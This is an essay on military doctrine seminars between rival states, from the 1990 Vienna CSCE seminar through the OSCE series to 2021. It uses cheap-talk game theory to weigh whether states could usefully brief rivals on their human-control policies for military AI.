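# Military doctrine briefings between rival states as a model for exchanging military AI policy

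## What a doctrine briefing is and why rivals hold them

On 16 January 1990 the military chiefs of 35 states met in Vienna to explain to one another what their armed forces were for and how they intended to fight. Colin Powell, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Mikhail Moiseyev, chief of the Soviet General Staff, spoke for their countries. The White House called the dialogue "unique in history" (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1990).

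In a doctrine briefing, officials of one state describe its military doctrine or policy to a rival and then take questions. One such seminar, in Vienna, ran for three weeks under the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), a forum that brought together NATO, the Warsaw Pact (the Soviet-led alliance) and a dozen neutral countries. More seminars followed. The Soviet Union and the United States also held such talks directly with each other, and in October 1989 the Soviet defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, lectured on Soviet doctrine at the US National Defense University. States that are now building artificial intelligence (AI) into their armed forces could brief their rivals in the same way on the rules they apply to it. The Cold War briefings had already raised the question of whether a rival would learn anything from this.

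### Two meanings of "doctrine"

Military doctrine is a state's official account of what its armed forces are for and how it means them to fight. Posture is the actual size, equipment, deployment and training of those forces. The Vienna seminar dealt with both. The CSCE's *Vienna Document 1990* (1990) describes its subject as doctrine "in relation to the posture, structure and activities" of conventional forces. In an interview during the seminar, Anton Slimák, the Czechoslovak chief of staff, said that his army existed only for defence, which is a statement of doctrine, and that it would take 850 tanks, a fifth of its total, out of service by the end of the year, which is a change in posture. The interview appears in English in JPRS's *Arms Control* (1990), a US government translation series.

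The definition of doctrine above is a compromise, because the two alliances used the word for different things. Sergei Akhromeyev, Moiseyev's predecessor, explained the Soviet meaning in a lecture to Polish officers. Doctrine, said Akhromeyev (1988) in *The Current State of Soviet Military Doctrine*, was a system of official decisions, binding on everyone in uniform, with a political side and a military-technical side. The political side covered whether the state would start a war, against whom, and for what. The military-technical side covered which forces to build, how to train them and how to use them. The US Joint Chiefs defined doctrine much more narrowly, as "fundamental principles by which the military forces guide their actions in support of objectives", a definition that Kipp (1990) set beside the Soviet one in *Western Threat Perception and the Military Doctrine of the Warsaw Treaty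 Organization*. Whether the United States would ever start a war was a matter for policy, which civilians made, and not for doctrine in this sense.

The mismatch could mislead a listener even if nobody lied. Suppose a Soviet general tells an American one that Soviet doctrine is defensive. The American, who takes doctrine to be about fighting, concludes that Soviet divisions train to hold ground. The Soviet general may sincerely mean only that Moscow will not start a war, even while those divisions practise attacking westward. Something close to this had been true for years. Yazov (1989) acknowledged in *Presentation at the U.S. National Defense University* that the political side of the doctrine had always been defensive, while the military-technical side had relied on "resolute offensive operations" to defeat an aggressor once war began.

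Soviet officers could also misread Western texts. An officer who took a Western text on striking deep behind the front as doctrine in the Soviet sense would be inclined to read a fighting technique as a statement of what the West wanted from a war. Akhromeyev came close to this in the Polish lecture. He cited NATO's concepts for attacking reserves and command posts far to the rear as signs that the alliance's forces had gone beyond what defence required, and he described surprise attack as the main aim of NATO's commanders.

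Kipp, who worked at the US Army's Soviet Army Studies Office, found that Western analysts disagreed about what "doctrine" meant. When the Warsaw Pact announced in 1987 that its doctrine was strictly defensive, some equated doctrine with defence policy and posture, others equated it with rules for combat, and others tried to separate an "operational doctrine" from the propaganda. The analyst Peer Lange proposed dropping the Soviet categories as a basis for talks and having each side set out its assessment of the threat, so that they would discuss the reasons for their fears as well as the numbers. Kipp instead wrote for Soviet readers in Soviet terms, to avoid "talking past each other".

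"Deterrence" also caused confusion. A *Frankfurter Allgemeine* report on the seminar, translated in the Foreign Broadcast Information Service's *Arms Control* (1990), described it as a purely Western concept. Eastern officers had usually called it "intimidation", but in Vienna they switched to "restraining". This sort of confusion is probably the easiest problem for a briefing to fix, because the audience can ask the officer speaking what a word was meant to convey, which readers of a published text cannot do.

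### Arming from fear

Rivals have reason to attend these briefings because of what political scientists call the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to make itself safer make its rival less safe. A state that fears attack buys tanks. Its rival can see the tanks but not the motive for buying them, and most tanks can be used for invasion as well as defence. Since wrongly assuming a defensive motive could lead to being conquered, the rival plans for the worst and buys tanks of its own, which the first state takes as confirmation of its original fear. This can go on for decades even if neither state wants a war.

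Commanders on the two sides described each other in nearly the same words. Akhromeyev counted 42 NATO divisions and 2,500 military aircraft in Central Europe in peacetime, said that major exercises increased these forces by half or even doubled them, and warned of a surprise attack under cover of manoeuvres. Two years later in Vienna, NATO commanders described the threat from the Warsaw Pact, in speeches excerpted in *Vojenská strategie* (Sládeček and Štěpánek, 1992). Admiral Dieter Wellershoff of West Germany said that the Pact's superior numbers and geographical advantage enabled it to launch a surprise conventional war, which he called his country's central security problem. General Richard Vincent of Britain said that the Pact's forces exceeded every reasonable norm for defence.

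Misunderstanding explains only part of this. Sládeček and Štěpánek, two retired Czechoslovak colonels writing after the Pact had dissolved, called Soviet strategy essentially offensive from the 1950s to the end. Kipp pointed to General Staff Academy lectures from the mid-1970s that taught that a campaign in Europe would open with surprise mass strikes on enemy airfields. Western officers who feared the Pact's posture were reading it more or less correctly, but they could not tell from it whether anyone in Moscow meant to attack.

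Kipp listed reasons why a rival's intentions are hard to judge, including secrecy, ambiguous evidence, the difficulty of measuring military power, errors of reasoning, bureaucratic politics and ideology. Secrecy did particular damage in the late 1950s, when it helped to produce the "bomber gap" and the "missile gap", Soviet leads that existed mainly in American estimates. Nikita Khrushchev was cutting Soviet forces at the time, but his boasts that Soviet factories turned out missiles like sausages obscured the cuts. A state that hides its weakness behind threats frightens its rival into building up its own forces.

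Yazov told his American audience that discussing doctrine would help to relieve fears that the two sides had built up over many years. This argument for briefings holds when the fears are mistaken. A state that does plan to attack is not caught in a security dilemma, and its explanation of its doctrine will either be false or make its neighbours more afraid.

### Confidence-building and arms control

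Doctrine briefings are a type of confidence- and security-building measure (CSBM). A CSBM is an agreed step, such as notice of exercises or an exchange of information, that states take to reduce the fear of attack without limiting weapons. The first such measures, which the CSCE states agreed at Helsinki in 1975, were mainly symbolic, according to *Confidence and Security Building in Europe* (1990), a Norwegian report on their history. Negotiators designed the next generation to make a surprise attack harder.

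The Vienna Document, which the CSCE states adopted later in 1990, required every state to tell all the others each year, by 15 December, how it organised its forces in Europe, down to the level of the brigade or regiment, with the location of each headquarters and the number of battle tanks. States also had to give 42 days' notice of any exercise involving at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks under a single command. A neighbour worried by unusual and unscheduled military activity could ask for an explanation and expect a reply within 48 hours.

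These rules make ordinary military behaviour predictable, without requiring any state to give up tanks, so that departures from it stand out. If an army gathers 300 tanks without notice, that is a warning to other states, whatever explanation the army gives. The rules left a gap, because a state did not have to give advance notice of an exercise that came as a surprise to its own troops. It only had to report the exercise when it began. An exception of this kind was hard to avoid if armies were to keep testing their readiness.

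Arms control in the usual sense caps or abolishes weapons. In January 1990, the 23 members of the two alliances were negotiating ceilings on tanks, aircraft and troops in Vienna's Hofburg palace, while all 35 CSCE states worked there on confidence-building, which included the doctrine seminar. The obligations also differed, because the CSCE's mandate was to produce measures that bound states politically but not legally, as NATO's declassified paper *Confidence Building Measures* noted. A government that ignored such a measure would lose some trust and reputation but would not break a treaty.

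Doctrine briefings are among the hardest confidence- and security-building measures (CSBMs) to verify. Inspectors can count the tanks at a base and find 600 where a state reported 400, but it is harder to show that a general has misrepresented the purpose of an army.

### What rivals could brief about military AI

AI widens the gap between what a rival can see and what it wants to know. A satellite photograph of a drone on a runway won't show whether the drone waits for a person's order before it fires. Two drones that look identical may differ in this because they run different software, and an update can change either one's behavior overnight.

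A briefing could cover a state's principles, its human-control policy and its approval process. Principles are general commitments, for instance that a commander remains responsible for whatever an AI-enabled weapon does. A human-control policy sets out which military decisions a person must make or be able to stop. An approval process consists of the reviews, evidence and signatures that a state requires before it develops or fields an AI-enabled or autonomous weapon. An autonomous weapon is one that can select and attack targets without further human action.

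Describing policy and procedure gives away less than sharing test data or software would. Suppose a state tells its rival that no autonomous weapon enters service until a panel of senior officials has reviewed its trials against jamming and decoys. The rival learns that such trials take place and who is responsible for them. It would also learn which decoys work if it had the trial results, and with the software it could practice against the weapon as often as it liked, look for flaws, or copy the software. A general staff is very unlikely to give an adversary either one, which leaves mostly policy and procedure to discuss.

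Disclosing this material still carries some risk. A rival that knows a software change must go through six months of review also knows roughly how long a weakness will stay open. The material also contains little that the listener can test for itself, which makes it fairly safe to share but weak as evidence.

The phrase "human control" is likely to cause the same confusion between states that "doctrine" has. One state may use it to mean that a person approves each target, while another may mean that a person launches the weapon and can call it off. Both could declare in good faith that their weapons stay under human control, and each could misunderstand how the other controls its weapons.

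### What a listener learns

Slimák summed up the first two days in Vienna by saying that all 35 chiefs of staff had stressed that their armies could serve only for defence. He seems to have meant this as good news, but it did not help anyone work out which of the 35 states to worry about. Economists call such statements cheap talk. A state planning an attack would say the same thing as a state that feared one, because the claim carried no penalty and no one in the room could check it.

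Sceptics at the time judged the Soviet Union by its past actions. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Another Look at the USSR's "Defensive" Doctrine* responded to the new Soviet language by listing past shocks, from the crushing of the Hungarian rising in 1956, through the Berlin and Cuban crises, to the invasions of Czechoslovakia and Afghanistan. The British government was more guarded. In March 1990 Archie Hamilton, a defence minister, told Parliament that senior Soviet officials claimed a strictly defensive doctrine but that Moscow was still debating its precise wording (Hansard, *Soviet Union*).

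A foreign listener at a doctrine briefing may hear a specific pledge and still learn little about what officers would do. Sládeček and Štěpánek recount a 1961 staff exercise in Prague at which the Soviet general Antonov, chief of staff of the Warsaw Pact's joint forces, asked Czechoslovak commanders what they would do if two sources confirmed that the enemy would attack with nuclear weapons within twenty minutes. The officer playing the front commander decided to strike first. Antonov replied that this made the officer the aggressor, since their side had declared that it would never be the first to use nuclear weapons.

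But the speakers in Vienna went further than calling themselves defensive. According to the *Frankfurter Allgemeine* report, the Czechoslovak representative confirmed that the Pact's strategy had been to roll quickly over the enemy from prepared positions near the German border, while the Soviet delegates listened in silence. This revealed little to NATO, which had long assumed as much, and the speaker served a new government with every reason to disown the old plans. Still, a delegation intent on keeping those plans would have had good reason not to confirm them.

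The questions were informative in another way. Eastern officers repeatedly asked what Western strategy was based on, and one question asked openly at the seminar was "How do you really see us?" An officer who has to ask that reveals something about what his own staff does not know, whether or not he believes the answer.

The dispute over doctrine briefings is partly about whether generals tell the truth, and partly about whether three weeks of speeches and questions can produce any statement that a state with hostile plans would not make just as readily. The same doubt applies to military AI, where a state can say "a human is always in control" as easily as "our army is only for defence".

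## How the Vienna seminars work

The 1990 seminar was the first of a series. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which succeeded the CSCE in 1995, ran the eighth in February 2021. The procedure starts with a written account of the subject, which governments should already have when officers address them at a seminar.

### The written exchange

Each OSCE state must send all the others a report on its defence planning every year. Lachowski (2004) traced how this requirement expanded in *Confidence- and Security-Building Measures in the New Europe*, a history from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. In 1990, states had to report only their military budgets for the coming year, using categories the United Nations had drawn up in 1980. In 1993, they agreed to add their plans. The report must now describe defence policy and doctrine, the intended size,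 structure, equipment and deployment of the forces, and expected spending over five years, with less detail for the last two years. It is due three months after the state approves its budget.

Reporting doctrine and plans together lets other states ask about apparent inconsistencies between them. For example, neighbours might question a government that describes its army as a territorial defence force but plans two new airborne divisions. The CSCE's 1990 text, which covered only budgets, gave states two months to send questions, and the state that received them promised to "make every effort" to answer fully and promptly. Later versions let states ask about the rest of the return as well. Under the 1999 revision, states also had to clear up discrepancies between their actual spending and the budgets they had reported earlier. Lachowski records no similar requirement for discrepancies between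 an army and its doctrine.

Twenty-two states failed to report on their defence planning in 1994, 16 in 1997 and seven for 2002, and many of the returns that did arrive were incomplete or unclear. Some of the states that did not report were new and at war, and had reasons for secrecy. Others could not do the paperwork. Neighbours could therefore infer little from a missing return, because they could not tell whether the ministry was secretive or overstretched.

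### A provision that only encourages

The seminars have a weaker formal basis than the written exchange because the 1990 text contains no rule about them. In its opening paragraphs, the CSCE only recorded that a seminar had taken place and that the states, "encouraged by the course of these discussions", would hold another in the spring of 1991. That second seminar was postponed to October.

The Vienna Document has had a standing provision for the seminars since 1999, when defence planning became its Chapter II. Paragraph 15.7 encourages states to "hold periodic high-level military doctrine seminars similar to those already held". The 2011 version, the latest, keeps the provision under the same number. The Vienna Document is politically binding and requires states to share their budgets, but it only encourages the seminars, so a state that never sends anybody to one breaks no commitment.

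The paragraph also does not set an interval. In 1998, according to an OSCE press release, participants suggested meeting every three to four years. After 2001 the seminars settled into a five-year cycle, and by 2021 the officials who opened the seminar described that interval as set by the Vienna Document.

### Calling a seminar

The Forum for Security Co-operation, the OSCE body for military matters, makes one decision to hold a seminar and another on its agenda and rules. Every OSCE state has a seat in the Forum and decisions need consensus, so one government can block a seminar or keep a subject off its agenda. For the 2021 seminar, the Forum made the two decisions in November and December 2020. The OSCE's consolidated summary (2021) collects them with the opening speeches and session reports.

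The state chairing the Forum has a good deal of influence. The chair appoints a moderator and a rapporteur for each session and picks the speakers from names that governments put forward. Italy did this in 2011, the Netherlands in 2016 and the United States in 2021. The American chair built the 2021 agenda around "four Cs": conventional deterrence, competition, co-operation and crisis response. "Competition" covered hostile acts short of war, such as disinformation and cyberattacks, and one state dismissed the whole topic.

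Delegations receive guiding questions in advance. One in 2021 was how states distinguish changes that a rival needs for defence from aggressive ones. Another was whether deployments and exercises threaten regional security more than changes in doctrine do. Keynote speakers must submit their texts beforehand so that listeners can prepare. The deadline was five weeks ahead in 2011 and eight days ahead in 2021.

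A keynote speaker gets up to fifteen minutes and a panellist up to five. Anyone else may speak for three minutes, down from five in 2011. Delegations are asked not to read out prepared general statements, which suggests that they otherwise would. The moderator can put questions, change the order of speakers and cut people off. Afterwards each rapporteur writes up a session in consultation with its moderator, and the chair uses these write-ups to report to the Forum.

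### The series

Lachowski describes the first four seminars. The OSCE published summaries of the sixth (OSCE 2011) and seventh (OSCE 2016) in the same form as the one for 2021.

| Year | Length | Who came or spoke | Theme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Three weeks (16 January–5 February) | Chiefs of staff of 35 states | Doctrine in relation to the posture, structure and activities of conventional forces |
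| 1991 | Eleven days (8–18 October) | Military delegations | Doctrines in transition and the restructuring of forces |
| 1998 | Three days (26–28 January) | Over 350 people from 54 states, with more than 30 chiefs of staff | The new security environment and the reform of armed forces |
| 2001 | Three days (11–13 June) | Senior defence and military officials, experts and academics | New risks, military reform and multilateral security |
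| 2006 | Two or three days | Senior officials | Doctrinal and technological change |
| 2011 | Two days (24–25 May) | Speakers mostly major generals and above, with several academics | Doctrinal and technological change and their effects |
| 2016 | Two days (16–17 February) | Speakers included the Dutch, Austrian and German chiefs of defence | Doctrinal change in the light of European security |
| 2021 | Two days, online (9–10 February) | Speakers mostly brigadier generals to lieutenant generals | Deterrence, competition, co-operation and crisis response |

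The most obvious drawback of the shorter format is that each country gets less time. In 1990 all 35 chiefs of staff spoke in the first two days, which left nearly three weeks for everything else. The 2021 timetable totaled ten and a half hours, including the opening and closing ceremonies, or about eleven minutes for each of the 57 states. Officials from 17 of those states gave prepared talks. The session on conventional deterrence, the subject closest to the old fear of invasion, lasted 75 minutes.

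Short seminars also leave delegates little time to consult their capitals and ask follow-up questions. Over three weeks, an officer can report an answer home, hear the general staff's view and return with a better question. The eleven-day seminar in 1991 still allowed some of this. Delegates repeatedly found that their terms were incompatible, and one proposal was for the CSCE's Conflict Prevention Centre to compile a comparative list of the terms and concepts in states' doctrines. A two-day meeting would probably not examine doctrines closely enough to reveal the need for such a list.

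The 1990 seminar led to an agreement to hold annual meetings on how states were carrying out the measures, and these meetings took over the discussion of budgets and planning. States later complained that the meetings handled defence planning too briefly and formally. Austria hosted extra dialogues on doctrine in 2017 and 2019 because it thought five years was too long to wait. Shortening the seminars therefore did not end discussion of the subject, but it did separate the generals who explain doctrine from the officials who go through the figures.

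### What happens when someone asks a question

The sharpest recorded exchange in 2011 was about arms control in general and gave no information about any particular army. One delegate asked whether agreements based on old doctrine still covered the right things. A speaker agreed that tanks and aircraft are easy to count but said that counting is useless in cyberwarfare. Another speaker thought parliamentary budget committees did more to restrain arms than any international agreement. A second delegate replied that a politician with a defence factory in the constituency might behave differently.

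A panellist did challenge US doctrine that year, after Lieutenant General Mark Hertling described how the US Army had rewritten it to fit recent wars. The panellist answered that the army was culturally resistant to developing effective doctrine against insurgents and preferred large conventional operations. A doctrine seminar ought to test this kind of claim, that an organisation's habits differ from its published texts. The OSCE's summary records no reply.

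Ten years later one delegation presented a white paper in which its foreign intelligence service assessed the threat from another OSCE state. The delegation said that aggression was a reality in the region despite arms control agreements and peaceful doctrines, and asked the panel how to change an aggressor's behaviour. The British panellist replied that co-operation was key, expressed support for democratic freedoms and then talked about the pandemic and climate change. Because the delegation had put its question to the panel, the accused state did not have to respond.

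The deterrence session in 2021 came closer to asking about posture. Participants asked whether the shift from small wars back to preparing for conflict between great powers posed a threat. The speakers, a British and a Lithuanian brigadier general, both said the changes only reflected the threats and that making them publicly was meant to reduce tension. Officers from two NATO members were unlikely to say anything else. One delegation worried about exercises close to borders but agreed with the speakers that transparency was the best remedy. Nobody asked either officer to reconcile a particular deployment with a particular sentence of doctrine.

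The hardest questioning in these records took place in 2016. Lieutenant General A. Tretiyak, an adviser to the chief of the Russian General Staff, told the seminar that Russia's military doctrine had not changed in recent years. The moderator asked whether Russia might return to the treaty that limits conventional forces in Europe. Tretiyak said it could in theory, but there was no need. A delegation asked why Russia had refused to work on updating the Vienna Document, and he answered that the necessary conditions did not exist while NATO was approaching Russia's borders. When another delegation asked about a long-standing peacekeeping force, he suggested sending the question to the diplomats.

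These answers show how easily a speaker can decline to explain, but they still revealed a little when compared with an earlier statement. In 2011 a Russian panellist told the sixth seminar that Russia would gladly engage in updating the Vienna Document "on a more balanced basis". Anyone with the OSCE's summary of that meeting could see that Russia's position had since hardened, and could ask why.

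The published record does not always let outsiders hold a state to what it said. In 2011 the rapporteurs named some of the states that spoke from the floor, but in 2021 they almost always wrote "one participating State" or "another delegation". Their 2021 session reports also leave out a state's complaint about nuclear doctrine during the deterrence session and the dismissal of "competition" as a topic, both of which the chair's closing remarks mention. These gaps do not affect a government with its own note-taker in the room.

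### What the seminar lacks, and where else to find it

Senior officers who may have no other contact meet in person at a seminar. The Italian chair said in 2011 that such meetings were a success in themselves. This benefit depends on who attends, and SHR Monitor's *2011 Vienna Document*, a page of news headlines, notes that high-level Russian delegates were absent in 2021 for the first time. Participants also get the same questions, which makes their answers easier to compare, and the seminar leaves a record that later questioners can use.

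Seminar participants cannot inspect anything. No rule requires a speaker to answer a question, and there is no set penalty for the speaker's government if the answer is false. Even the written exchange requires more, since states at least promise to make every effort to answer questions.

Other parts of the Vienna Document partly fill this gap. The *Vienna Document 1999 Fact Sheet*, on the Federation of American Scientists' website, lists observation of exercises, inspections, evaluation visits, visits to air bases and demonstrations of new weapons. Inspectors go to an area to see what forces are doing there, while evaluation visits check whether a unit matches what its government has reported. General Tom Middendorp, the Dutch chief of defence, told the 2016 seminar that states carried out about 90 inspections and 45 evaluation visits a year. In 2015 a Dutch team had inspected part of south-western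 Russia along the Ukrainian border, and Russian inspectors had visited the Estonian forces.

Air base visits come closest to a briefing that the audience can check. Under rules the CSCE adopted in 1990, each state with combat aircraft must open an air base to the others, but no more than once every five years. The visit lasts at least 24 hours. Visitors hear a briefing on the base's purpose, see every type of aircraft there, and can talk to commanders and troops. If the briefing describes a training base but the crews talk about long-range strikes, the visitors will notice. The host still chooses the base and decides what visitors may see.

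Two generals used the seminars to ask for confidence-building measures that cover more than equipment and activity. In 2011 the German general Markus Bentler asked to include military doctrines. In 2021 a Swiss general, J.-P. Theler, proposed shifting from exchanging quantities to exchanging verifiable information about how complex military systems work together. Other participants in 2011 had denied that quality could be measured.

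### When doctrine and posture disagree

Harald Müller, director of the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt, argued at the 2001 seminar that a stated doctrine may be useful even if a seminar cannot establish whether it is sincere. In *Multinational Security Cooperation and Military Doctrines in the OSCE Area*, Müller (2001) wrote that other states can learn from a doctrine what the forces they can see are supposed to be for. If doctrine and posture contradict each other, the contradiction "provides important information in itself".

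If a state declares a thoroughly defensive doctrine while its forces are built for attack, its neighbours will conclude that it is trying to deceive them, however clumsily, and will adjust their own defences. If it declares an aggressive doctrine without the equipment, training or deployments to carry it out, its neighbours can see that it is bluffing and can ask why. Müller thought the cause was most often fear or a sense of inferiority, which patient and discreet diplomacy might ease.

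On this view, a listener does not have to believe the speaker as long as the doctrine is specific and the listener can observe the military posture independently, which the inspections and visits partly allow. "Our army is only for defence" is too vague, whereas a single inspection could disprove "We keep no bridging equipment within 100 kilometres of the border".

But honest states can also have mismatches between their doctrine and their forces, as Müller's paper shows. OSCE states had agreed to take part in peace enforcement, which requires forces that can move fast over long distances and concentrate firepower. A neighbour could easily mistake such forces for an invasion army, whatever the doctrine said. Funding delays can cause the opposite mismatch. Germany had promised its allies new capabilities, but its parliament, intent on reducing debt, was going to fund them late. A doctrine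 that calls for capabilities a state doesn't yet have may therefore come from an overcommitted defence ministry rather than a bluff.

At the 2016 seminar, Tretiyak said that under Russia's doctrine it would use military means only to protect its own and its allies' interests, and only after exhausting non-violent ones. Middendorp had already complained there that Russia was holding huge exercises without notice, some with tens of thousands of personnel, and said that NATO had tripled the number of its war games in response. That is roughly the reaction Müller predicted. But NATO was responding to the exercises and to the war in Ukraine, and it would hardly have done less if Russia had said nothing about its doctrine. Tretiyak counted the strengthening of NATO and the approach of its bases among the threats to Russia, while NATO officers described the same measures as defensive. Each side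 thought the other's forces didn't match its words, and took this as proof of what it already believed.

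## When a statement that costs nothing can still inform

The argument against believing a doctrine briefing is that honest and dishonest states would say the same things. A state that requires a person to approve every strike by its armed drones will tell its rival so, but so will a state that has this rule on paper and ignores it in the field, because it would gain as much from the rival's trust. By this argument, the briefing should not change the rival's opinion.

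Many scholars concluded that relations between states are too hostile for costless talk to have any effect, and that a rival could learn only from costly acts, such as building arms or mobilising troops. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, traces this view to the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote that words are "not inherently credible when they emanate from an adversary".

The argument rests on the unstated premise that the speaker wants the listener's trust whatever the truth is. Trager gives the example of an employer who has a well-paid job and a badly paid job to fill and cannot check an applicant's experience. Normally the applicant will exaggerate. But if the well-paid job is flying an airliner and the other is serving drinks on it, an applicant who lies about flying hours may end up at the controls without enough experience to fly. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in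 *Cheap Talk*, make the point more generally. Talk costs nothing in itself, but people act on it, and a misinformed listener may do something that hurts the speaker as well.

Rival states share some interests. A state whose drones fire without waiting for human approval has reason to warn its rivals, unless it wants a war. Without the warning, enemy pilots might fly close to the drones because they expect a person to hesitate before firing. The state still has an incentive to appear more careful than it is.

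### Wanting slightly too much trust

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out what a speaker with such mixed motives can communicate. If we apply the standard textbook case to drones, the reliability of a state's human control over them is a number *t* between 0 and 1. The state knows *t*, but the rival starts out knowing only that every value is equally likely. The rival hears the state's message and then chooses how far to trust the state. It does best when its trust equals *t*, while the state would prefer trust of *t* + *b*, where *b* is the state's bias. Each side's loss grows with the square of the gap between the rival's trust and the level that side prefers, and both sides know *b*.

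An exact report cannot work here. If the rival took every figure at face value, a state at 0.60 with a bias of 0.05 would report 0.65. If the rival then learned to subtract 0.05, the state would report 0.70, and so on. A rough report can work because a state with only a few grades to choose from cannot exaggerate slightly. It has to claim a whole grade higher, which may bring more trust than it wants.

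A state exactly on the border between two grades must be indifferent between them, so the trust it wants must be halfway between the trust each grade would earn. Each grade must therefore be wider than the one below it by four times the bias. With *b* = 0.05, that is 0.2. Three grades fit between 0 and 1, with widths of about 0.13, 0.33 and 0.53, so the cut-offs are near 0.13 and 0.47. A fourth grade does not fit, because the extra widths alone would add up to 1.2. With *b* = 0.25, a second grade would have to be wider than the first by the whole length of the scale, so only one grade fits. Every state then sends the same message, which carries no information.

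| Bias *b* | Most grades possible | Cut-offs | Cut in the listener's average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 81% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 | 63% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | None | 0% |

The flattering grades are the vaguest. With the smallest bias in the table, "our control is good" covers 0.47 to 1, while "our control is poor" covers only 0 to 0.13. A rival therefore learns most when a state admits that its control is poor. A state with nearly perfect control can only say "good", which earns it a trust level of 0.73, the midpoint of that grade, so it has a motive to offer proof.

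How far this applies to real general staffs depends on the size of their bias, which nobody can measure. Trager warns that judging how far two parties' interests overlap is much harder than it looks. There is also always a second equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies that neither side would gain by changing alone, in which talk conveys nothing. The rival ignores the briefing because the officer might say anything, and the officer has no reason to be informative because the rival ignores the briefing. Farrell and Rabin think this outcome is absurd between people who share a language, since listeners start from the ordinary meaning of a sentence and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. But the two alliances did not fully share a language in 1990, when "doctrine" meant different things to each, and "human control" may also mean different things to rival states.

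### Promises that serve the speaker either way

Briefings also cover what a state plans to do, and promises raise a further difficulty. Farrell and Rabin call a promise self-committing if the speaker, once believed, has reason to keep it. They call it self-signalling if only a speaker who intends to keep it would want it believed. In 1990 the game theorist Robert Aumann described a game in which a promise is self-committing but not self-signalling.

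In Farrell and Rabin's version, two hunters each choose between stag and rabbits. If both hunt stag, each gets 9. If both hunt rabbits, each gets 7. If they choose differently, the stag hunter gets nothing and the rabbit hunter gets 8. Suppose Artemis promises Calliope that she will hunt stag. If Calliope believes her and hunts stag too, Artemis does best by keeping the promise, since 9 beats 8. But if Artemis plans to hunt rabbits, she still wants Calliope to hunt stag, because she then gets 8 instead of 7. Artemis will make the promise whatever she intends, so Aumann concluded that Calliope learns nothing from it.

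A state's promise not to field autonomous weapons if its rival also holds back has the same weakness whenever a state that plans to cheat would also gain from the rival's restraint. Most promises of military restraint have this problem.

In *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, Charness (2000) tested Aumann's claim on 252 people in Barcelona, almost all students. They played ten rounds for money with anonymous partners who changed each round. Two players who co-operated got 90 points each, and two who played safe got 70 each. A player who co-operated alone got 50, 10 or 0, depending on the version, while the partner got 80. In the main sessions, one player in each pair sent a written note, "I intend to play" followed by a choice, before both players chose. In other sessions, the sender chose before writing the note, or nobody could send notes. Charness also ran a prisoner's dilemma, in which betraying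 a co-operating partner earned 120 points instead of 90.

| Session | Senders who promised to co-operate | Promises kept | Pairs in which both co-operated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note, then choice | 95% | 94% | 86% |
| Choice, then note | 82% | 57% | 38% |
| No notes | – | – | 16% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, note first | 79% | 10% | 2% |

Aumann's claim failed in the main sessions, where promises that should have meant nothing raised joint co-operation from 16% to 86%. Promises worked about as well in a version where a lone co-operator got nothing, so that co-operating made sense only for a player at least 87.5% sure that the partner would co-operate too. Students simply feeling bound by what they had written can't explain this, because nine in ten broke their word in the prisoner's dilemma sessions, where doing so earned them more.

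Promises had much less effect when the sender had already chosen what to do before writing the note. Two of the six groups in those sessions co-operated almost throughout, two hardly co-operated at all, and two stayed mixed. On the strictest statistical test, Charness found no significant difference between these results and those from sessions without notes, though looser tests showed a small one. The order should not logically matter, but having the sender choose first seems to have made players think harder about why the sender would write the note.

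Briefings on weapons already in service resemble the sessions in which the choice came first, because the state has already decided and its audience knows this. A briefing on a weapon still under design is closer to the main sessions, and on this evidence it has a better chance of changing what both sides do. But general staffs have histories with each other, unlike Charness's students. In an earlier experiment that Charness cites, both players sent messages, as rivals at a seminar do, and the messages helped less. Players promised to co-operate 81% of the time and did so 42% of the time, compared with 19% without messages.

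### Talking down an arms race

*Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) adds this kind of talk to a model in which two states decide at the same moment whether to build a new weapon. If neither builds, both get zero. A state that builds pays a cost *c*, which only it knows, and gains a small advantage if the other has not built. A state that doesn't build while its rival does loses *d*, which is larger than any possible *c*. Nearly every state would prefer that neither side build, but will build if it expects the other to. A few have costs so low that they always build.

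A few states that would build regardless of what their rival does can start a race between two states that both wanted to avoid one. If, for example, the loss from falling behind is 10, the advantage from building alone is 0.1, and the cost of building is spread evenly across states between 0 and 8, only 1.25% of states would build regardless. But a state whose cost is just above 0.1 will build as a precaution if it allows for a 1.25% chance of facing one of them. This raises the share that builds to 2.8%. Allowing for that larger share raises it to 4.7%, then 7.1%, then 10%, and so on until every state builds. Baliga and Sjöström prove that this happens with certainty whenever costs are spread out in a suitable way, however rare the aggressive states are.

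Each state can now send a message first, "Dove" or "Hawk". If all the tougher states said Hawk and all the gentler ones said Dove, the race would still be certain, because an aggressive state does not want to alert its victim. Baliga and Sjöström found a less obvious pattern that no state has a reason to depart from. Ordinary states, with high costs, say Dove. The most aggressive states also say Dove, to catch others unarmed. States in between say Hawk, because they care most about matching the other side. Two Hawks recognise each other as tough but not aggressive, and neither builds. A Hawk and a Dove both build. When two Doves meet, the aggressive ones build and the ordinary ones do not.

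The talk works because it separates the in-between states from the group that says Dove. Without it, fear of a few aggressive states spreads through the in-between states to everyone else. With it, an ordinary state that hears Dove faces either another ordinary state or, rarely, an aggressive one, and it can accept that risk. If aggressive states are rare enough, the chance of an arms race falls from one to nearly zero.

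Baliga and Sjöström's result about talk holds only if the advantage from arming alone is small, the two states' private costs are unrelated, and each state acts as a single decision-maker, with no faction that profits from tension. The gain from striking first must also be modest. If it is large, they say, the problem becomes one of deterrence and the result no longer applies. They also found a second equilibrium with the same messages, in which peace holds only about half the time, and nothing in the model guarantees that states reach the better one.

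In the model, a dovish message informs the listener only because some states choose to send a harsher one. If every state sends a dovish message, the listener learns nothing from it. The first two days in Vienna in 1990 look uninformative by this standard, because all 35 chiefs of staff gave dovish messages.

### How much an answer is worth

Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, shows what questions can add. In an illustrative case, a rival thinks there is a 50% chance that a state enforces human approval of drone strikes. The state's representative says that it does. A state would say this whether or not it enforced approval, so the rival's estimate stays at 50%.

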